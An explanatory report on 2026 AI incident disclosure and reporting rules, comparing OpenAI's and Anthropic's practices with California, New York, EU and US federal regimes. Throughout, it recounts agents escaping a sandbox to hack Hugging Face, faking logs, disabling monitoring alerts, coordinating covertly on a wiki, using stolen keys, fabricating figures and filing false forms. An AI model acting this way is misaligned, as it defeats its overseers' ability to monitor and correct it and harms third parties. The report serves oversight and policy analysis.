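A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not shorten the time before discovery. Only better monitoring can do that. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. It found the Philadelphia tip four weeks later. In October it turned off internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught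 such behaviour.

The wiki case has a different profile. If the visitors of 21 June were OpenAI staff, as the Nightingale researchers infer, then the company knew within a month of the agents' first post. It confirmed the episode 76 days after that visit. Here, detection was fairly quick and nearly all of the delay came from the decision about whether to tell the public. (OpenAI did tell at least one regulator. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when.)

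### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI responded to the criticism over the wiki by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework is a written procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, so a case need not involve a security breach or an injured party.

Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, which the safety and alignment teams then investigate. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, the teams must establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether the event affected anyone outside the company, and whether public disclosure is appropriate. They also assign the case to one of three tracks.

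| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed date |

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can require it to withhold details. Responsible disclosure is the computer-security convention of telling a system's owner about a flaw before publishing it, so that the owner has time to fix it.

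OpenAI previously tended to hold findings until it could collect several into one report or add them to a new model's system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It now calls this practice "ad hoc" and no longer intends to wait until it has solved a problem before publishing. A published report should say what happened, what harm resulted, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next.

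OpenAI's own safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish an incident, and an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). OpenAI says it leans towards transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is. It also wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, which implies that the current criteria leave a good deal to judgement.

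The deadlines apply to the simpler cases, many of which will be internal. Cases that affect outsiders will often go on the track with no deadline, even though outsiders most need to know about these. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki case probably would have too. There is a good reason for the lack of a deadline, since an investigation that involves another company's systems takes longer and OpenAI doesn't control all of it. Still, the framework could have set a deadline for the initial notice alone, but it makes that notice optional.

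Anthropic published the Philadelphia tip nine business days after finding it. That is within OpenAI's target for a minor investigation, although OpenAI's framework would probably have exempted the case from any target.

### The first reports

OpenAI released six reports along with the framework:

- An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, wrote instructions to itself in the summaries that it used to carry on with long tasks. Some told it to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
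- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, summaries hid mistakes, invented missing historical data and concealed mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model that was looking up a company's earnings searched for access keys that others had left exposed online and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
- On two occasions models uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking the user. In one of them, a model had worked out an answer and uploaded a file so that it would have a source to cite.
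- Models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet put it on a public hosting site so that they could share it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

Most of these would never reach the AI Incident Database, but several would likely count as control incidents because the agents broke explicit limits.

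However, the reports give little information about timing or frequency. OpenAI says it observed the six behaviours in the last six months, but the earliest event dates from October 2025, more than ten months before publication. Both statements could be true if OpenAI didn't notice that event until the spring, which would mean it went undetected for at least four months.

OpenAI also warned that the reports describe individual instances and do not show how often misalignment occurs. The warning is correct, because the reports do not give the total from which the instances were drawn. The 27 summaries could be alarming or trivial, depending on whether OpenAI searched a thousand summaries or a hundred million. Counting reports does not show the frequency either, because OpenAI can put 27 instances into one report or split a single episode into several.

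The company attributed the incidents to security controls that were too weak to catch the behaviour and to models that had improved faster than it expected. According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts put more weight on the controls and say that basic precautions would have prevented many of the recent incidents. If they are right, a series of incident reports may reflect how a company sets up its tests as much as it reflects the company's models.

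In September OpenAI reported that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. On 20 October it disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system that flags misbehaviour by its models. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no affected outsiders and said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation". The company was still assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

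That October report shows what the framework can do. Neither victims nor outsiders could have detected the event, so the public would not have known about it without a voluntary report or an employee willing to talk. The event is also troubling because agents that switch off alerts interfere with the system a company relies on to find incidents.

### Other developers' practices

OpenAI says that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosing misalignment, and developers have taken different approaches. OpenAI has a misalignment framework, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a section on how the company identifies, investigates and reports "critical safety incidents". A case can therefore fall under either procedure or both.

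After internal reviews, Anthropic has published batches of cases grouped by type of behaviour. The commitments it made in August deal mainly with finding and preventing incidents. The July break-ins happened in environments run by outside partners, so Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. This addresses a gap that can arise in schemes that rely on employees to flag incidents, because the people who see an incident first may work for another organisation.

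Incidents also become public in two other ways. Google confirmed one in September after the press reported it, and Meta disclosed one long after it happened. xAI's clearest public signal came when its head, Elon Musk, backed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for managing the pace of AI development, but his endorsement doesn't commit xAI to anything specific on incidents.

Because of these differences, a developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse in comparisons between companies than one that does neither. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the known control incidents of 2026, and they have also published the most about their own incidents.

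### Can companies be left to choose?

Critics of voluntary disclosure object that the company picks the cases. Outsiders learn only of incidents that its monitors detect, its staff flag and its safety teams choose to publish. Someone reading six reports can't tell whether they are the six worst cases, the six easiest to explain or the only six. According to Mint, an AI systems expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

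The wiki episode supports this objection. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If OpenAI had known about the wiki since June, it knew of a similar case at the time. The new framework doesn't remove the problem, since an employee who loses an argument about disclosure can appeal only to senior leadership, and OpenAI employees accused executives of pressuring them to stay silent.

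Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events and that lawmakers should expand them. He wants the public to hear about the next incident whichever company it comes from. OpenAI's voluntary rules can't ensure that, even if it follows them perfectly, because they don't bind other companies. In October, the White House took a narrower step than requiring public disclosure. On the day of Anthropic's report, officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*.

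Developers have two reasonable replies. The first is that the logs are vast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face incident alone (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A single false tip on a police website is easy to miss among the records of a large company's tests. This largely explains the 72 days in the Philadelphia case. It explains much less of the wiki case, where the agents left thousands of posts and visitors from OpenAI's network had apparently seen the site in June.

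They also reply that affected third parties need to be told before the public. An Anthropic model exploited a flaw in a university's server, and if Anthropic had named the university before it could fix the flaw, anyone could have tried the same thing. Some victims also prefer to stay anonymous. These are good reasons to withhold names and technical details, sometimes for weeks, but weaker reasons for not disclosing the incident at all. A company can say that its agents entered an outside organisation's systems without naming the organisation.

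Outside reviewers could in principle check what a company leaves out, but so far they have worked on the company's terms. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had a few days at OpenAI's offices to review roughly one week of events, which excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said groups like METR depend on the companies for access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

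Anthropic gave METR considerably more room to investigate the company's cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree. This answers much of Wildeford's complaint about time and scope, but not Krueger's about dependence, because METR still needs Anthropic's consent to continue beyond the eight weeks.

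Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as a more permanent arrangement. He committed Anthropic to it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see incidents that a company had decided not to report. Their value to the public will depend largely on whether they may disclose these incidents when the company objects.

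## Which incidents must developers report to governments?

As of mid-November 2026, two laws in force require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to an authority: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU AI Act. New York's RAISE Act will also require this from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has demanded reports since October but has not made them a legal requirement.

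These laws mostly require developers to report incidents to officials, not to the public, so a developer can meet its legal duty without the public learning about the incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
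|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Developers above the same computing threshold | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report on AI safety |
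| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of these models | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by default |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Providers of these systems | "Serious incidents" | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | Nothing by default |
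| Super Intelligence Force demand (US) | AI developers | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | The Force | Not specified |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (US) | Nobody; the practices are voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, but nobody was injured. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends on a few words in each law.

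### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to meet this definition in late January. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies must report.

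Under the law, a reportable event is a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four kinds. The table compares the Hugging Face breach with those definitions, as reproduced on the legal reference site Counsel Stack.

| Kind of incident | Deciding words | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or removal of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) | "results in death or bodily injury" | No injury |
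| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Far smaller, on the known facts |
| Loss of control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Control lost, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

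Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's text clearly supports him on the first three kinds of incident.

The fourth is harder to judge. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the breach, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If the false entries hid what the agents did from OpenAI, that looks a lot like deception that subverts monitoring.

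California's AI law excludes evaluations only in the fourth kind of incident, and only if the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack. On a literal reading, a model that faked its logs during a hacking test could still trigger the duty to report.

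The case then depends on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' behaviour matches two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Breaking into a company to find the answers to a test falls far short of that threshold, though someone could still argue that agents with these skills and habits make such a disaster more likely. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so his statement doesn't settle how the fourth kind of incident applies to the faked logs.

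A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable aim for a law about catastrophes, but it means developers don't have to tell the state about the kind of event that might precede one. Pho writes that SB 53 also did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta or the episode on the German wiki.

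Part of the explanation is political. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, who believes it would have covered the breach. Amendments then narrowed SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed independent audits that were due to begin in 2030 and excluded models below the computing threshold. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the breach it has called for a stronger SB 53.

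If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it discovered its agents' role. According to Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend a report when they learn more.

The public sees very little of these reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out company names and any details that could compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If no developer thinks it has had a critical safety incident, the first summary may contain almost nothing.

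Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, also invites members of the public to submit reports confidentially. Officials must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review those from the public. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can pass their reports to other authorities. Through these reports, officials could learn of incidents that a company has misclassified, but not of incidents below the law's threshold.

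Compliance is uncertain even among developers above the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't check because the reports are confidential. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published by Public.Law, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who has to comply.

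### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, make rules and publish a yearly report on AI safety. Developers will pay for the office through fees.

Sources differ on when the 72-hour reporting period begins. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must report whenever they "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which the period runs from the determination that an incident occurred.

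The difference could be larger than the gap between 72 hours and 15 days. Suppose a developer finds suspicious logs on Monday, has good reason to suspect its own model by Tuesday, and finishes its investigation three weeks later. If a 72-hour reporting period began with reasonable belief, it would end on Friday. If the period began with a formal determination, it might not start until the investigation ended, and the developer would largely control when that happened.

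New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026, bringing it closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The two laws list the required contents of a report in nearly the same words, judging by the summary from IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. IRMI also notes that only the attorney general can enforce the New York act, so a company that suffered a breach could not sue under it.

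The act was not in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it did not apply. Its faster deadline might not have helped much anyway, because it covers only events that meet New York's definition of a critical safety incident. If that definition follows California's, a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same questions about injury and catastrophic risk.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has two separate incident-reporting duties, one covering developers of the most capable models and the other covering AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit.

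Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about these incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

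Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The words "directly or indirectly" and the inclusion of rights make this definition much broader than SB 53's. The harm does not have to be an injury or a billion dollars in damage, but it must have occurred, so the definition leaves out near misses.

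The Act gives no number of days for these models. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, fills the gap. Companies that sign it commit to sending a first report within these limits, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
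| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories also promise to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A provider that hasn't signed still has the duty in Article 55 but must show in another way that it complies.

Most people would call the Hugging Face breach a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, because agents broke into a company's production systems. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so the five-day reporting limit would have ended on 25 July.

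The Act's own wording is less clear, because its definition doesn't mention cyberattacks. The breach would have to count as serious harm to property or as a violation of rights such as data protection. KQED reported in July that nobody yet knew whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. One of the models in the attack was unreleased, and the test was supposed to stay inside OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that the exemption applied, or that the test became testing in real-world conditions as soon as the agents reached the internet.

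OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The event fell below California's threshold, but the report to the EU doesn't prove that the law there required one, since a careful company may report a doubtful case. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, which was after the breach.

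EU incident reports are confidential by default. According to GovAI, the EU also does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

The second duty, in Article 73, covers "high-risk" AI systems. Their providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. They have 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty would fit many of the failures in public databases, such as a hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates, but not the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model under test rather than a product used for one of the listed sensitive purposes.

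Article 73 has little practical effect for now. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The amendment left the separate duties for general-purpose models in place.

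### The federal demand of October 2026

President Donald Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI strategy. Five days later, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, the Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. Geo News (2026) reports that the public affairs director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, posted the demand on X and called the process "not optional".

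The wording is broad enough to cover almost anything, including the Hugging Face breach. It doesn't define "incident" or "immediately", and it doesn't exclude minor incidents.

It also has no clear legal basis. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays coverage by Anadolu Agency and Axios, the report specified no sanctions and no way to monitor compliance. The Polish broadcaster RMF FM also notes the lack of penalties in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, although according to the statement, the administration would not tolerate late reports.

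The Force's head, Jay Clayton, has since suggested that the duty doesn't exist yet. On 17 October he described mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has 120 days from its creation, until 1 February 2027, to send recommendations to the president. At its first formal meeting it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer. Until a law or binding rule follows, the demand is best understood as a warning from officials few companies would want to ignore.

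The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October are far more precise. Under them, a developer should notify every party whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those used only to reach the final target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. After meeting its legal duties, the developer should also share control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. National Law Review notes that these voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems it compromised.

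By this standard, the Hugging Face breach is a clear control incident because the agents' actions were "uninstructed". OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside a test, and nobody had told them to leave it or attack another company. The breach might not have counted under a definition that excluded any kind of activity an agent had been told to carry out.

But the practices impose no duty, so the classification had no legal consequence. They may still gain some force indirectly. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that failed to warn a victim might then have to explain to a court why it ignored federal advice.

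The practices also refer developers to existing cybersecurity law, where a mandatory reporting rule is close but not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, will generally require covered organisations to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have a general duty to report to CISA, and other organisations do so voluntarily. CISA released a more detailed reporting form on 9 November but didn't change who has to use it.

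CIRCIA may be poorly suited to incidents involving misbehaving AI agents, even after it takes effect. It covers operators of critical infrastructure, which are more likely to be an agent's victims than its developers. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company might have to report the intrusion within 72 hours, and might not yet know whose agent it was.

In November, NIST released a report on its May workshop. Participants asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted contracts to state which supplier must notify whom. MeriTalk reports that NIST will examine what information AI incident reports need. This work may matter because four authorities can't easily combine the reports they receive if each asks for different facts.

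### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, argues that reporting laws should have produced a reliable account of the summer's events and did not. Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
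4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences when it reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would do most to change the outcome of the Hugging Face case. They would extend reporting to events without deaths or enormous losses, and it would no longer matter that the agents were in a test. The fourth addresses a problem that Hugging Face faced, since it detected the attack before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents. With a dependable way to identify an agent's operator, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI straight away.

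The third recommendation would stop a company from setting the terms of an inquiry. Pho reports that the outside researchers who examined the breach agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A regulator's investigator would have little reason to accept those limits.

A duty to report near misses is harder to write. If it covers every blocked attempt to leave a test environment, a large developer might have to send thousands of reports, and officials could miss the important ones. If it covers only attempts that nearly caused serious harm, companies will again decide which cases count. The federal definition of a control near-miss is a starting point, but a workable law would probably also need examples, and perhaps periodic summaries instead of separate reports for minor cases.

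### Reporting beyond frontier models

GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus leaves out much of the danger. They published the memo through the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University.

Matias and Zhang object first to thresholds based on computing power. The amount of computation that went into a model is a poor guide to what an agent built on it may do. A weaker model that can browse the web, run code and make payments without supervision may be riskier than a more powerful one that only answers questions. They would therefore look at an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which someone uses it.

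Their best example is a June experiment at the University of Toronto, which showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The experiment shows that an incident need not involve a company that SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers. It was a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that such worms are already causing harm.

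Open models cause a second problem, because a developer can't see what happens after someone downloads its model. If a small business runs an agent on its own server using an open model, and the agent deletes a client's files, the model's developer has no logs and may never hear about it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which could include the businesses that build and use agents.

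They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They say there is no reliable scientific method to minimise this. If they are right, an agent's own account of an incident is weak evidence, and a report that relies on it may be wrong even when the company is honest. This strengthens GovAI's case for preserving logs and other data.

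Wider coverage would burden small businesses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of companies with large legal departments, but a rule for everyone who uses an AI agent could also cover a dentist with a booking assistant. Matias and Zhang anticipate part of this objection and call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A single duty for everyone still seems unwise. A legislature could instead let the public and small businesses report voluntarily through a simple form, and require reports only for agents with considerable autonomy in settings where mistakes can do serious harm.

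### Objections and safe harbours

Developers have good reasons to be wary of reporting duties, especially if the duties become broader. In a candid report, a company discloses what failed, when it found out and what its engineers already knew. As Hoefer points out, that information is as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

This can affect what companies write down. National Law Review advises them to consider having a lawyer direct investigations, so that legal privilege protects the findings. The advice is sensible for a client, but the most informative account of an incident could then stay in a law firm's files while the regulator gets a short, cautious one. New York has tried to reduce the pressure. According to Berman and Oberfield, companies there can qualify their liability by distinguishing what they controlled from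 what a third party did.

Another concern is the burden of overlapping rules. If all the current and planned rules had been in force when a reportable incident came to light on 20 July 2026, the developer might have had to report it to New York by 23 July, the EU by 25 July and California by 4 August, and the Super Intelligence Force would have expected a report immediately. During those days, the developer's staff would also have been trying to stop the agents and help the victims. Many commenters on CIRCIA raised similar concerns, asking CISA for clearer definitions and less overlap between federal rules.

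SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The October practices probably wouldn't qualify, since they are voluntary and set no deadline, but a future federal rule could. Until then, a common form with a short first notice and a fuller report later would help more than longer deadlines, because victims benefit most from early warning.

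Reports can also contain trade secrets and details that would help someone repeat an attack. This is a strong argument for confidential reporting channels, which the state and EU laws already provide. But if only one agency reads a report, other developers may repeat the mistake. GovAI's seventh recommendation would require authorities or companies to share the lessons from incidents.

The usual answer to companies' fear that reporting will expose them to liability is a safe harbour. For example, a company that reported promptly and truthfully might avoid a fine for the failure it disclosed. Whether this is fair depends on what the protection covers. If it covers only the report, a victim could still use the underlying logs in court and seek compensation, but if it covers the incident itself, a company could injure someone and escape responsibility by reporting it. There are strong reasons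 to prefer the narrower version, with no protection for companies that hide evidence or repeat a failure they had promised to fix.

A state such as New York or California can create a safe harbour that restricts its own agencies, but it can't stop a federal prosecutor or a court in another country from acting. A safe harbour also doesn't help a company report incidents it hasn't noticed. GovAI recommends a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how much fear of liability suppresses reporting by AI companies. Counting reports wouldn't be enough to measure this, so a regulator could have independent auditors look for incidents in a sample of each participant's preserved logs and check how many the company had reported.

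## Why are incident counts hard to compare?

Even if developers reported every incident on time, two totals could differ for reasons unrelated to safety. One record may count an episode once while another counts every message in it. Journalists miss some harms, editors add old events to new batches, and most entries don't name the AI system involved.

### One episode, several totals

A single incident in a database can cover thousands of individual actions. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists OpenAI's agents' use of a German wiki as a message board as one incident, number 1668, with three reports attached. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts.

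The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the same episode. Two date from 4 September. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023 as the start of the agents' activity, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the takeover in spring 2024. Both dates are wrong, since the agents were active in May and June 2026. The third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dates from 6 September. It puts the number of messages at more than 18,000 and treats the wiki takeover and the attack on Hugging Face as one event.

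Language models wrote all three summaries. The wrong dates may have kept the duplicates from being caught, because the monitor checks for duplicates by comparing summaries, and summaries that date the same takeover a year apart seem to describe separate events.

The same monitor also makes the opposite error of combining separate cases into one entry. An entry from 31 July, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers several cases, including breaches at Hugging Face and the cloud-computing company Modal. The Hugging Face attack therefore appears in two entries, once with Modal and once with the wiki.

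European regulators might not count the dormant wiki full of agents' posts as an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki doesn't fit neatly into any category in the EU's code of practice, such as a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property.

| Way of counting the wiki episode | Total |
|---|---|
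| Reportable incidents under the EU's code of practice | Possibly 0 |
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 1 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | At least 3 |
| Account names the agents used | More than 3,700 |
| Posts or edits | About 15,000 to 18,000 |

The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the 20 visa applications that Anthropic described as one case in one report. Someone could reasonably count them as one incident, because a single weakness in a test caused them all, or as 20, because the model submitted a real form each time.

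Press coverage sometimes leaves out the details needed to tell whether two articles describe the same incident. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, mentions a model that submitted forms to an undisclosed government website, but doesn't say how many. This could be the visa case or a different one, so an editor who had only this article and a second one about the State Department couldn't be sure whether to create one entry or two.

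Similarly, one of OpenAI's six September reports covers 27 summaries, so six is a count of documents and not of actions.

A public database can count a great deal of harm as one incident, as with Discord's mistaken bans. In the batch Atherton described in February 2026, one incident covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements, and another covers Waymo cars that reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. The sexualised images that Grok made for users of X also count as one incident. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour, which would be about 160,000 a day. The OECD monitor likewise has one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for losses that affected users around the world.

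Two delivery robots, one from Serve Robotics and one from Coco, crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. The crashes count as two incidents, while a fraud against 5,000 investors counts as one.

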